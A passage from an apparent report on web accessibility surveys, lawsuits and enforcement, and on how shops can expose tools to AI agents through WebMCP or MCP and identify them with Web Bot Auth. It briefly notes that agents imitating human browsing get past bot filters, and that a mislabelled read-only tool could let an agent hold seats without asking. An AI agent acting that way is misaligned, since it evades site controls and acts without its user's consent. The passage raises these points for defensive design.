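In a survey of a million pages, chance alone can't move the failure rate by a whole percentage point, although Ott thinks a statistician would probably attribute the rise to normal variation. A change in the list of sites or in the testing tool could move it that much, and WebAIM (2024) reported both in that year's survey. Small differences between years are therefore weak evidence of a trend, and it is safer to conclude that the rate has barely changed in seven years.

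The pass rate is also a crude measure, because a page with one error counts the same as a page with a hundred. According to WebAIM (2025), 23.4 per cent of home pages had five errors or fewer. The rate does not show that pages with few errors had been improving over several years while pages with many had been getting worse.

Six types of error make up 96 per cent of the total, and they have been the same six throughout the series. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) gives the latest figures for five of them:

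- low-contrast text, on 83.9 per cent of home pages
- images without alternative text, the description a screen reader reads out in place of the picture, on 53.1 per cent
- form fields without labels, on 51 per cent
- links with no text for software to read, on 46.3 per cent
- buttons with no such text, on 30.6 per cent

The sixth is failing to declare the page's language. *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (2026) used a different tool, Axe, and also found that contrast, link names, button names and image descriptions were among the few dominant problems.

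Low contrast doesn't affect an agent that reads the accessibility tree, but a missing name does. *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026) reports that the average home page has 6.9 form fields, a third of which lack a proper label.

### Whether ARIA causes errors

Pages that use ARIA have more errors than pages that don't, although the whole point of ARIA is to help. The average number of errors per page was:

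| Survey | Pages with ARIA | Pages without ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 59 | about 44 |
| 2025 | 57 | 27 |
| 2026 | 59.1 | 42 |

(The 2024 figures follow from WebAIM's statement that pages with ARIA had 34.2 per cent, or 15, more errors.) Agiledrop concludes from the 2026 figures that "wrong ARIA is worse than no ARIA". That is often true of a single element. If a developer labels something a menu and it doesn't behave like one, a screen reader user gets misleading instructions instead of none.

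However, the table doesn't show this. Pages with ARIA had almost the same number of errors in all three years, even though the amount of ARIA on the average page rose by about half. The gap doubled and then shrank because the number of errors on pages without ARIA changed. By 2025 only about a fifth of pages had no ARIA, so they are a small and possibly unusual comparison group.

WebAIM has repeatedly cautioned that pages with ARIA are more complex, and complexity could produce the errors by itself. Studies that compare a site with itself provide some evidence for this. Amjad, Danish and Jah (2024), in *Accessibility Issues in Ad-Driven Web Applications*, found that third-party advertisements increased violations on 67 per cent of the websites they examined. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) reports that accessibility scores fell on roughly half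 of the sites and rose on about 15 per cent after a visitor accepted cookies, which causes many sites to load more content. Each site had the same owner and developers before and after, so their skill can't explain the difference.

But complexity is only part of the explanation. In the 2025 survey, pages with a modern HTML5 declaration had nearly twice as many elements as other pages but only 5 per cent more errors. WebAIM also found that 35 per cent of ARIA menus directly created barriers, because they lacked markup or keyboard behaviour that such menus need.

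So the overall correlation is weak evidence of ARIA's effects, but the figure for menus shows that developers often misuse it. A better test would remove the ARIA from a sample of pages and have screen reader users try both versions. An automated count would not be enough because it misses the most misleading ARIA, such as an order button named "Search", which passes because it has a name.

### What automated tests miss

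The Government Digital Service (GDS) monitors public sector websites in the UK. Its usual test starts with Axe, an automated accessibility checker. An auditor then moves through each page using only the keyboard, enlarges it to 400 per cent and looks for other faults that software is unlikely to find.

Low contrast was the most common failure on the 1,151 websites that GDS tested in this way between January 2022 and September 2024, as it was in WebAIM's survey. The next three failures are not among WebAIM's six error types. On 76.3 per cent of sites, keyboard users couldn't always see which element they had selected. On 63.6 per cent, some part of the page didn't work with a keyboard, and on 55.4 per cent the layout didn't adjust to a small screen or high magnification. WebAIM's figure of 96 per cent therefore reflects only the errors that WAVE can detect, and a site that fixed all six types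 could still be unusable for someone who can't use a mouse.

The issues that GDS found in these tests were still concentrated, though less strongly, with ten criteria accounting for 80 per cent of them.

Human testers also make mistakes. Göbbels and colleagues cite research in which experts missed 32 per cent of the true problems, and 20 per cent of the problems they reported were false alarms. Competent testers can also disagree about criteria that look testable. For about half of the criteria in WCAG 2.0, fewer than 80 per cent of experts agreed on the verdict.

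### Why simple faults persist

Most of the six common errors are easy to repair. Linking a label to a box, for example, takes a few characters of code. But when GDS asked organisations it had monitored what obstacles they faced, 53 per cent of the 276 respondents named funding, the same share named awareness of the regulations, and 45 per cent named training. GDS also observed that knowledge is lost when staff leave or change roles, which may explain why some sites become less accessible again after a redesign.

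Göbbels and colleagues give similar reasons for private companies in the Netherlands, and add that these companies faced no penalties for failing to follow the standards. Companies also don't write all the code on their pages. For example, a shop that rents space to an advertising network has little control over the code that appears there.

WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) argues that barriers also persist because organisations find it easy to overlook their effect on disabled users. This seems right, and it would explain why knowing how to fix a page has not been enough. For example, the sighted manager who approves the ticket shop's new checkout can use it without meeting the barriers that disabled customers face.

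### Lawsuits, deadlines and purchasing in the United States

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bars discrimination by businesses that are open to the public, but no federal regulation sets a technical standard for their websites. Disabled people enforce the law by suing. If they win in federal court, the court can order the business to remove the barrier and pay their lawyers' fees, but they can't get damages under the ADA.

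Launey and Vu (2026), of the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, counted 3,117 federal lawsuits over website accessibility in 2025, 27 per cent more than in 2024. Totals that include state courts are less certain. ADA Compliance Pros points out that UsableNet, which sells accessibility services, charted cases adding up to 5,114 for 2025 in one publication and gave a total of 4,928 in another.

The number of accessibility lawsuits is still rising. Vu, Launey and Ryan (2026) counted 5,006 federal suits in the first half of 2026 under the part of the ADA that covers businesses, including suits about physical premises. For websites alone, Equidox's *2026 Midyear Accessibility Lawsuits* (2026) cites a UsableNet projection of more than 6,000 federal and state suits by the end of the year.

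The Justice Department first proposed website accessibility rules for state and local governments in 2010, withdrew them in 2017, began again in 2023 and finished in 2024. Governments serving 50,000 people or more had until 24 April 2026 to comply. Four days before that deadline, the Department postponed it to 26 April 2027. Smaller governments and special districts also got an extra year, until 26 April 2028.

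The Department said it had overestimated public bodies' staffing and the technology available to them. It had expected software to do more of the work, and it now considers that generative AI can't yet repair inaccessible content reliably at scale. It estimated that the delay would save public bodies about $2.8 billion over ten years, mainly because they would spend the money later. It could not quantify the losses to disabled people. Accessibility organisations had objected that a delay would penalise institutions that had already done the work. The Department is also considering changes to the substance of the rule, so a council that complies now may not meet the final requirements.

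A third approach works through purchasing. *Research Challenges in Management and Compliance of Policies on the Web* (2008) notes that Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to make their websites accessible. The law also covers the technology they buy. Agencies commonly ask a vendor for a conformance report, which shows whether the product supports each accessibility criterion fully, partially or not at all, with remarks on the gaps.

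A conformance report is more useful than a general promise because a buyer can check a specific line and refuse to sign the contract over it. But the vendor usually writes the report and could lose the sale by being frank. For the ticket shop, such a report might matter most when the shop buys booking software and wants to know what the software's tools do.

### Monitoring and complaints in Europe

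The EU's Web Accessibility Directive of 2016 requires each public body to publish an accessibility statement that lists known faults, and to give users a way to report others. Member states must monitor a sample of sites. The Norwegian Digitalisation Agency's *WAI-Tools Documentation of Pilot Monitoring* describes a trial of this monitoring on four public bodies.

The UK kept a very similar system after leaving the EU, and GDS has published unusually detailed results. After a test, GDS sends the organisation a report, normally waits 12 weeks and then rechecks the faults it found. If too many remain, it recommends that an equality body consider enforcement.

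GDS found 29,787 issues on 1,203 websites and 21 apps, and the organisations fixed 55.3 per cent of them during the process. In the standard tests, 3,693 issues remained when GDS retested, and it couldn't retest another 8,596 because the page had gone or nobody had replied. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the rules in Great Britain, wrote to 93 bodies in England and Wales that hadn't done enough, and 66 of them complied without formal enforcement.

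The accessibility statements were less impressive. At the first test, 85 per cent of the sites and apps had one, but in the standard tests only 8 per cent of statements met the legal requirements. Some organisations had copied the sample text without filling in their own details. After the monitoring, 65 per cent of these statements complied, though many listed planned repairs whose dates had already passed.

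An organisation can still report more faults in its accessibility statement than a test would find. Uutilsynet, Norway's accessibility authority, gave 255 public websites an average of 91 points out of 100 in a mostly automated trial, whereas the compliance rate in public bodies' own statements was 82 per cent. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but an organisation that has tested its site by hand will know about faults that software doesn't find.

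Few people used the official complaint route in the UK. People who cannot resolve a complaint with an organisation can go to an advisory service, which passed only 12 cases to GDS in 32 months. Some complaints probably ended before reaching GDS, since 14 per cent of the organisations in its survey had received one directly. GDS looked at more than 1,200 sites and apps, but would have looked at only about a dozen if it had waited for complaints.

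The European Accessibility Act extended the duty to many private businesses, including online shops, from 28 June 2025. Very small firms that provide services are exempt. The first two court rulings came from France in 2026, after associations of blind and visually impaired people sued supermarket chains.

In May, a court in Lille dismissed the case against Auchan because the French law in question didn't apply to the company the associations had sued, according to Silktide (2026), which sells accessibility software. BCLP's *Understanding French website accessibility laws* (2026) explains that the court still considered the site obviously inaccessible. Customers who couldn't use the site were left without a remedy because the legal duty fell on one part of the group and the website belonged to another.

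In June, a court in Caen ordered Carrefour to make its shopping site and app accessible within six months. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that Carrefour must pay €500 for every day it is late and that the associations that sued received €10,000 in provisional damages. The court refused to suspend the site in the meantime because that would have shut out every other customer too. A full year of delay would cost Carrefour €182,500, which is little for a supermarket chain, so the order may matter more as a precedent than as a financial threat.

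### Whether enforcement improved websites

The simplest way to judge the laws is to compare websites they cover with those they don't. Göbbels and colleagues did this for Dutch sites in WebAIM's 2022 data, when the law applied to the public sector but not to private companies. The 566 public-sector home pages averaged 23.6 errors, and the 2,758 private-sector ones averaged 53.6.

Public sites are simpler, which could account for some of the gap. But page size can't be the only reason, because errors also affected a smaller share of elements on public home pages (3.8 per cent) than on private ones (5.9 per cent). Advertising might be another reason, since council websites rarely carry any. The comparison covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether public sites were already better before the law.

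In *Does the law make a difference?*, Inal and Torkildsby (2025) tested the accessibility of every Norwegian municipal website before a new legal deadline, just after it and a year later. The number of problems changed significantly, in a direction they regard as encouraging, but most sites still had violations in the final test. The study had no comparison group of sites outside the law, so some of the progress might reflect ordinary redesigns.

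Other evidence suggests that a legal duty has little effect if the organizations bound by it don't know about it. Herrero-Alonso and Escudero-Mancebo (2024), in *Assessment of Web Accessibility Regulation Adherence by Institutions with Compliance Obligations*, found that Spain's public sector had made progress while private companies with legal obligations lagged far behind. They think the main cause was ignorance of the law.

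The UK's monitoring gives the most direct evidence, because GDS told organisations about specific faults and then checked whether the faults were gone. It isn't clear how long the benefit lasts. GDS later retested 47 sites that it had tested in 2020 or 2021. The average number of issues per page had fallen from 3.3 to 2.0, but the number of sites with an acceptable result was still 23, because six had improved and six had got worse.

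It is too early to judge the European Accessibility Act. Agiledrop treats WebAIM's poor figures for 2026 as a sign that the progress companies made before the deadline hasn't lasted. But WebAIM ran its scan only eight months after the Act began to apply, and it scanned sites worldwide, many of which have no European customers.

Together, the studies suggest that laws have probably reduced the number of faults, especially where an authority tests sites and follows up. They provide no evidence that a law produces full compliance. Several years after the rules took effect, GDS found issues on all but 10 of the 1,151 sites in its standard tests.

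### Settlements and repairs

Critics of the American system argue that lawsuits mostly produce payments. A company can settle a claim, pay the plaintiff's lawyer and leave its website much as it was. After talking to the defence lawyer Minh Vu, Rosenthal (2026) writes in *Why Settling One ADA Claim Doesn't Prevent the Next* that the conditions behind the first claim often remain. According to UsableNet's *The State of ADA App and Web Accessibility Lawsuits in 2024*, about a quarter of the suits filed in 2023 were against companies that had been sued before.

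A few people file many of the claims, which adds to the suspicion. Barclay Damon's *Website Accessibility Lawsuits* (2026) names five recent plaintiffs who have filed 104 suits between them, and says such suits fall mainly on small businesses. People other than defendants object too. Groves, in *Drive by demand letters and lawsuit threats do not help advance accessibility*, worries that mass demand letters harm the work of real advocates. He prefers structured negotiation, in which the two sides agree on changes without a lawsuit, and mentions more than 60 settlements that the disability lawyer Lainey Feingold and her co-counsel reached this way.

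Feingold puts much of the responsibility on companies. She writes on her site, LFLegal, that their duty to communicate effectively with disabled customers is decades old and that they could easily find out what to do. On this view, there are many lawsuits because many websites are inaccessible. Private suits are also the main form of enforcement left when the government postpones its own deadlines.

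Some evidence suggests that the threat of a lawsuit leads to repairs. WebAIM noted in one survey that the kinds of websites facing more complaints and lawsuits were among the most improved. Level Access, another company that sells accessibility services, reports that a retailer got a case dismissed in 2026 with the help of documented, continuing work on its site. If courts often reward such work, repairing a site becomes a better investment than settling one claim after another.

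The figure for repeat defendants gives some support to both sides, since it shows that a settlement often fails to end a company's problems and that failing to fix the site can be expensive. Nobody seems to have counted how many barriers companies remove after a settlement, whereas GDS records whether each fault it reported is still there. Many of the figures in this debate come from defence lawyers and companies that sell compliance, both of which gain clients when businesses fear a lawsuit.

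Feingold's negotiated agreements are also settlements, so the useful distinction is probably between settlements that list repairs, which someone then verifies, and settlements that only close the case.

### What agent interfaces can take from this

The first lesson is to begin with a few criteria that anyone can test. WCAG's 55 criteria at levels A and AA overwhelm many organisations, yet a small number account for most of the recorded faults. The ticket shop could start with one for each tool:

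| Tool | Criterion | Test |
|---|---|---|
| search_events | A search changes nothing | Compare the seat map and the account before and after |
| hold_seats | A hold covers at most four seats and ends after ten minutes | Ask for five seats, then hold four and look again after eleven minutes |
| buy_tickets | Repeating the same order doesn't charge the customer twice | Send one order twice from a test account |
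| change_email | The old address receives a warning | Change a test account's address and check the old inbox |

All of these test what the tool does. Much automated accessibility testing checks only that a label exists and can't verify that it is accurate. A shop that described hold_seats as "check availability" would pass a test that checks for a description, but a tester who compared the seat map before and after calling the tool would notice that some seats were no longer available.

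Most shops will never read such criteria, so the software they build on has to meet them. In WebAIM's 2025 survey, home pages made with the site builder Webflow averaged 28.4 errors, while those made with the shop platforms Shopify, WooCommerce and Magento averaged between 69.6 and 85.4. Some of those errors may come from the images and advertising that shops add to their pages. The three shop platforms ran more than 63,000 of the home pages in the survey, so if each platform supplied a correctly described hold_seats tool, a very large number of shops would offer it without hiring a specialist.

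Platforms can make accurate tool descriptions the default without overriding any honest shop's preferences, since no honest shop has a reason to want a false description. A default robots.txt file, by contrast, may not reflect what a site's owner wants.

Finally, the shop should publish a short statement listing known faults in its tools, the date of the last test and a person or team to contact. The statement should also name the authority to approach if the shop doesn't answer, and the legal entity responsible for the interface, so that a customer doesn't sue the wrong company, as the associations did with Auchan.

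Both the customer and the agent's provider should be able to use this route. A customer whose agent held seats by mistake may never find out, or may blame the agent. The provider can see the same tool fail for hundreds of customers in one afternoon and send the shop the calls that went wrong.

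## Choosing the interface that agents will use

The ticket shop can let agents use its ordinary pages, register tools in those pages through WebMCP, or run a separate server for agents. The choice affects who can watch a purchase and how precisely the shop can limit it.

### Pages, page tools and a separate server

Ordinary pages need the least extra work, because the shop has to make them accessible to disabled customers anyway. Agents read these pages through the accessibility tree, screenshots or both. According to *Building Browser Agents* (2025), the references that agents use to click on items in the tree are stable enough for short sequences of actions. SitePoint reports that Google's Project Mariner and OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent combine page structure with images, while Microsoft's Playwright MCP, which automates browsers, supplies the tree instead of screenshots.

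With WebMCP, the page offers functions such as hold_seats, and the browser passes the agent's calls to them. These functions exist only while the page is open.

A separate server would probably use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol from the AI company Anthropic that lets agents find and call tools. The server can offer hold_seats even when nobody has the shop's website open. But the developer has to duplicate the user's login and session on the server, according to an unofficial guide to the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft.

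| | Accessible pages | WebMCP tools | MCP server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can watch | The user, in the browser. The shop sees ordinary page requests | The user, if the page shows the result. The shop, if its code records the call | The shop, call by call. The user sees only what the agent's app displays |
| Whose login | The customer's session in that browser | The customer's session in that browser | A separate sign-in that the shop has to build |
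| What the shop can restrict | What the account may do, for people and agents alike | Which tools each page offers, and what inputs they accept | Which tools the server offers, and every call to them |
| What breaks when the page changes | The agent may lose a button and have to read the page again | Nothing, if the code behind the tool still works, but its description may be out of date | Nothing directly, but the server may keep applying old prices or rules |

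Restricting a site's tools doesn't stop an agent from using its pages. If the shop withdraws buy_tickets, an agent can still open the checkout page and press the button. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* says that ChatGPT may fall back on ordinary browsing when a site tool is unavailable. The shop's servers therefore have to enforce every important limit, whether a request comes through a tool or a page.

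WebMCP also doesn't ensure that the user is watching. Chrome for Developers (2026) describes it as mainly for browsing with a human in the loop, but Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer who works on the proposal, told the W3C TAG that the interface can't verify whether a human is controlling the browser.

### How a page offers a tool through WebMCP

A page registers a tool by giving the browser a name, a description, an input schema and a function to run. In the format that Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Imperative API*, document for Chrome, hold_seats might look like this:

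```
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: 'hold_seats',
  description: 'Reserve 1 to 4 seats for 10 minutes. ' +
    'Takes no payment. Nobody else can buy them meanwhile.',
  inputSchema: {
    type: 'object',
    properties: {
      performanceId: { type: 'string' },
      seats: { type: 'array', items: { type: 'string' },
               minItems: 1, maxItems: 4 }
    },
    required: ['performanceId', 'seats']
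  },
  annotations: { readOnlyHint: false },
  execute: async (input, { signal }) => holdSeats(input, signal)
});
```

The input schema uses JSON Schema, a common format for describing data. It requires one performance and between one and four seats per call. It doesn't limit the number of calls, so the server also has to count held seats.

An agent on the page gets the list of tools from the browser, picks one and sends its inputs. The browser then runs the tool's "execute" function inside the page, using the customer's session, and returns the result to the agent. The browser also translates the tools into MCP's format, so the developer only has to write JavaScript functions (Brosset, 2026). If the user or agent cancels the call, the function receives a signal to stop, but seats that the server has already reserved stay reserved unless the shop writes code to release them.

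A page can also turn an HTML form into a tool by annotating the form. Chrome calls this the declarative API and calls the method described earlier the imperative API.

Browsers separate websites by origin, which is roughly the site's address, such as https://tickets.example. By default, a page can list only the tools that pages from its own origin have registered. Suppose the theatre's website embeds the ticket shop in a frame and has its own chat agent. That agent can use the shop's hold_seats tool only if the shop names the theatre's origin when registering the tool and the theatre's page requests tools from the shop's origin.

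The theatre must also use the browser's "tools" permissions policy to let the frame register tools. By default, only the main page and frames from the same origin can register them, so an advertisement in a frame from another origin can't add a tool. But a script that the shop loads directly into its page runs with the shop's origin, so the policy treats it like the shop's own code. The shop can switch WebMCP off for a page by sending the header "Permissions-Policy: tools=()".

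Farolino pointed out that an agent can remember personal information from one site and carry it to another, and that no interface inside a web page can prevent this.

Finally, the shop can attach annotations. Setting readOnlyHint to true means the tool changes nothing, and untrustedContentHint means its output may include text the shop can't vouch for, such as reviews. Chrome has added consequentialHint for significant or irreversible actions. All three are false by default. For the ticket shop, sensible values would be:

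| Tool | readOnlyHint | untrustedContentHint | consequentialHint |
|---|---|---|---|
| search_events | true | true, because promoters write the descriptions | false |
| hold_seats | false | false | false, because holds expire |
| buy_tickets | false | false | true |
| change_email | false | false | true |

An agent can use readOnlyHint to decide when it may skip asking the user (InfoQ, 2026). Wrongly marking a tool as read-only therefore matters more than describing it clumsily, because an agent might then use the tool to hold seats without asking anyone. The annotations are only hints, and the browser doesn't check that a tool behaves as labelled.

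### Who supports WebMCP and who uses it

WebMCP remained an experiment in late 2026. In June, Chrome opened an origin trial, a limited test that sites sign up for, starting with Chrome 149. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) gives Chrome 156 as the last version in the trial, and Klepper and Beaufort's documentation still carried the trial label on 26 November. Early adopters have also had to rewrite their tools, because the editors removed two functions from the interface in March and later moved the whole interface to a different part of the browser's code.

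Other browser makers are divided. Microsoft, which helped write the draft, has run a trial in Edge, and Brave has experimental support. The team behind WebKit, Safari's engine, opposes the proposal. Mozilla was neutral in August and still discussing its position in November. In interim comments published on 26 October, the W3C TAG saw value in WebMCP but listed concerns to address before it ships.

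Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* reports that products using WebMCP arrived in August. Shopify added ten tools to every shop that uses its Liquid templates, including one that takes the customer to the checkout but doesn't complete the purchase. A day later, Cloudflare offered a preview that lets customers add WebMCP to their sites from its dashboard. OpenAI then let ChatGPT's desktop browser call such tools.

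Cloudflare's scan of popular domains, as reported by LLMBase, found WebMCP on 2,853 of them at the end of August, about one for every 32 with a robots.txt file. Many are probably Shopify shops. The same scan found 554 sites with an MCP server card, a file that announces a site's MCP server. In April, fewer than 15 sites had either a server card or an API catalog, a similar kind of file, according to webhosting.today (2026).

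Farolino reported about 172 million registrations of imperative tools in Chrome's trial and only 20,000 of declarative ones. He read this as a sign of what developers want, but the figures are weak evidence for that. A page registers its tools whenever it loads, so a few busy sites could produce most of the total. Minutes of a call that same week also mention a couple of million declarative registrations, far more than 20,000. A registration also doesn't mean an agent called the tool. Neither OpenAI nor Shopify had published numbers for calls, completed tasks or errors when Search Engine Journal looked in August.

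### Why second versions fall behind

In the early years of the web, many organisations gave disabled people a separate text-only site instead of repairing the main one. The first WCAG, in 1999, accepted a separate accessible page only as a last resort, and warned that such pages generally get fewer updates. This is because staff and most customers look at the main site every day and notice a wrong price, but few of them ever open the text-only page.

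Tools for agents can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the ticket shop shortens its holds from ten minutes to five and changes the countdown on the page but forgets to update the tool's description. An agent holds four seats and waits seven minutes for its user to agree, but by then the shop has released them. InfoQ describes a worse case, in which an agent calls a refund tool that still follows an old policy. The call succeeds, so neither the agent nor the shop gets an error message.

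People may also be unable to see what the shop offers to software. W3C TAG is concerned that WebMCP creates a description of the page that human visitors and screen readers might not be able to reach, and that users may have to ask the agent which tools exist. ChatGPT's browser partly solves this with an arrow in the address bar that turns blue while ChatGPT is using one of the page's tools. The arrow opens a list of the tools, which shows whether each can make changes. WebMCP doesn't require other agents to provide anything similar. OpenAI also warns that site tools may expose functions that aren't otherwise on the page.

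Even the shop's owner may not know what the tools contain. Shopify wrote them for its merchants, and its documentation doesn't cover whether merchants can edit the descriptions or turn off individual tools.

WebKit's objection goes further, with its engineer Mike Wyrzykowski arguing that if agents struggle with a page, its HTML and ARIA have a gap that developers should close for everyone. Grigsby (2026) quotes him with approval in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*. In the longer passage in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, Wyrzykowski adds that tools won't be as reliable as promised, because an agent still chooses one by interpreting its name and description. Some TAG members fear that sites will stop making pages accessible once agents no longer need them to.

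This last worry is plausible but hard to test so soon. Most sites had inaccessible pages long before WebMCP, so agents' need for good markup can't have been a strong incentive yet. It could have become one, though, and tools would weaken it.

### ARIA written for agents

Relying on shared markup has its own danger. In October 2025, OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* advised site owners to add descriptive ARIA roles, labels and states to buttons, menus and forms so that the Atlas agent could use their pages more easily. Kick Point, a marketing agency, soon told its readers that ARIA was no longer just about compliance or disabled users.

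Roselli (2025) predicted in *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO* that marketers would fill ARIA with keywords, as they have done with image descriptions for decades. He had already seen this in ARIA labels. If a shop used ARIA to rename its "Hold seats" button "Hold seats cheap London theatre tickets best price", a sighted customer wouldn't notice, but a blind customer would have to listen to the whole phrase each time.

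OpenAI's advice would help disabled people if developers followed it accurately, but it starts with ARIA, which WebAIM's surveys show developers often misuse. HTML5 Accessibility's *ChatGPT sez Build with semantics first* objects to the advice partly for this reason. Semantic HTML is a better starting point, as the title suggests. An ordinary HTML button already has the right role and works with a keyboard, so the developer has less to get wrong.

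OpenAI then scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after launch, and moved its agent into ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the browser no longer receives updates. Any labels developers wrote for Atlas are still on their sites, where screen reader users have to put up with them.

### The example of llms.txt

In September 2024 Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, proposed llms.txt, a text file at a site's root that summarises the site for language models and links to the pages they should read. It spread quickly because companies that host software documentation began generating it for their customers. But in April 2025 John Mueller of Google wrote that he knew of no AI service that had said it was using llms.txt, and that server logs showed AI services didn't even check for it.

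The evidence for 2026 is thinner but supports the same conclusion. In mid-2026, OpenAI's advice to publishers covered robots.txt, the "noindex" tag and ARIA but didn't mention llms.txt. LLMBase's list of 15 signals for agents, taken from Cloudflare's data, doesn't include it either. Some agents may still read the file, particularly when a developer points them to it, but a site has no good reason to expect that a visiting agent will.

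WebMCP is in a better position because OpenAI released a product that uses it and Shopify added it to its shops in the same month. The ticket shop should look for that kind of documented support before it publishes anything for agents, while keeping in mind how quickly Atlas disappeared.

### The case for tools, and what tests have found

A pop-up or a renamed button can interrupt an agent at any step of choosing seats on the page. A call to hold_seats avoids those steps, and the shop can record the tool's name and inputs instead of inferring the agent's action from a series of page loads. The record is most dependable on an MCP server, which receives every call directly. A WebMCP function runs on the customer's computer, so the shop's server can record which tool the agent used only if the page reports it.

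Farolino's best argument against relying on markup alone is that Mac apps have a good reputation for accessibility, yet Apple's Siri operates them only through App Intents, a system of declared actions much like WebMCP's tools. Yoav Weiss, who works on Shopify's tools, adds that shops already offer functions such as searching store policies, and that HTML couldn't define all such actions in advance. Tools might also help disabled people. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft lets assistive technology call them, so someone who can't operate a calendar on a page might be able to choose a date through a tool.

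The most useful measurements come from Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*. They built four simulated online shops with 4,421 product offers and gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest graphics card or completing an order. One agent read the pages through the accessibility tree, without screenshots, and another called each shop's MCP server. These are averages across four models from OpenAI and Anthropic:

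| | Accessibility tree | MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed exactly | 57% | 62% |
| F1 score, all tasks | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| F1 score, basket and checkout tasks | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| F1 score, vague product searches | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Tokens per task | 241,136 | 139,569 |
| Model cost per task | $0.52 | $0.27 |
| Time per task | 291 seconds | 62 seconds |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1. It gives partial credit and falls when an agent misses correct products or adds wrong ones. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes.

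The MCP agent was much faster than the agent that read pages, and cost about half as much. Its advantage in accuracy is less certain. The MCP servers searched by meaning, while the page-reading agent used each shop's ordinary search box, so some of the improvement probably came from a better search engine. Results for basket and checkout tasks also varied widely by model. With GPT-4.1, the page-reading agent completed all of them and the MCP agent completed 73 per cent, whereas with GPT-5 the figures were 67 and 93 per cent. There were only 15 such tasks, so one failure changes a result by almost seven percentage points.

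These were 2025 models, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes with either interface. The speed difference is likely to last longer, because the page-reading agent needed 23 steps for an average task.

Steiner and colleagues didn't test WebMCP. Idan Levin, whose company published a benchmark of it, told the W3C TAG that agents working through the page used roughly five to ten times as many tokens as agents using WebMCP and took four to five times as long. Farolino cites similar results from independent developers. Levin's and Farolino's employers both have an interest in WebMCP's success, and neither set of figures includes a comparison with an MCP server. It is plausible that WebMCP is faster and uses fewer tokens than working through the page, since one call replaces many steps, but the size of the difference will depend on the site.

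### A sensible combination for the ticket shop

The shop should start with accessible pages, because disabled customers need them and agents will fall back on them. It can then add WebMCP tools that run the same functions as the page's buttons. The countdown and the description of hold_seats should both take the length of a hold from one setting, so that they match. The page could also include a short list of the tools, so that customers can see them without asking an agent.

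An MCP server is worth the extra work only if customers want agents to book seats when no page is open. Customers then can't watch the seat map change, so the shop has more reason to set low limits.

The declarative API is the better choice for change_email because the task is a single form, and the same labelled field can serve the customer, the screen reader and the agent. W3C's accessibility reviewers want the group to develop this approach first. Farolino replies that many tasks don't fit a form. He is probably right about seat maps, so hold_seats needs the imperative API and a person to keep its description accurate.

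## Identifying the agent and the person it acts for

Every hold and every order reaches the ticket shop as a web request, whether the agent uses the shop's pages, its WebMCP tools or its MCP server. The shop may want to know whether the sender is automated, which company runs it, which customer it serves and what that customer authorised. Most evidence sent with a request establishes only one or two of these facts.

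### What different kinds of evidence establish

| Evidence | Automated? | Which company? | Which user? | What did the user authorise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Only if the sender admits it | Only if the sender is honest | No | No |
| Published IP ranges | Yes, if the provider uses the range only for agents | Usually | No | No |
| Web Bot Auth signature | Yes, because the sender declares it | Only the web address that vouches for the signing key | No | No |
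| Customer's login session | No | No | Yes | No |
| Delegated login token | Yes | Yes, if the issuer checked the agent | Yes | Permissions and a time limit, but not each choice |

Any program can copy another's user-agent string, so the Duke researchers had to look for impostors among the bots they counted. Even an honest agent may have a reason to leave its own name out of the string. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, and presents itself as Chromium so that pages display properly.

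An IP address is harder to fake, because the server sends its reply to that address. A provider can publish the addresses its agents use, as Google did for its user-triggered agents in March 2026, according to its *Changelog*. But many providers rent addresses from a cloud company, which may later rent them to someone else, and buying a dedicated block is expensive. If a site blocks an address because of one bad bot, it also blocks everyone else who uses that address, and Nottingham (2026) notes in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* that these users get no explanation. Published addresses don't help identify an agent in the customer's own browser, because its requests come from the customer's home IP address.

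A login session identifies the customer but not the agent. The server also can't be sure the customer is involved, because an agent logging in for its user looks much like a thief taking over the account, as PPC Land points out.

Nothing in the table detects an agent that poses as an ordinary browser and signs nothing, so the shop can only guess from the agent's behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that agents that imitate human browsing routinely get past sites' bot filters, so published counts of agent traffic are probably too low.

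### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a draft standard that lets automated clients sign their requests cryptographically. *WG Action* (2025) announced an IETF working group for it that October. The group planned to finish the main specification by April 2026 but did not adopt a starting draft, written by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, until that September.

The provider creates a pair of keys. It signs with the private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The provider publishes the public key in a key directory, a file at a fixed path on its own domain. A site can therefore recognise an agent it has never dealt with, without first exchanging passwords with the provider.

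Suppose a customer has asked an agent for two seats on Saturday for under £80. The agent has held two seats at £38 each and now sends the order. Its provider's domain is agent.example, and a backslash marks a line that continues:

```
POST /orders HTTP/1.1
Host: tickets.example
Content-Digest: sha-256=:(hash of the order):
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path" \
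  "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1"); \
  created=1796472000;expires=1796472060; \
  keyid="(fingerprint of the key)";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:(the signature itself):
```

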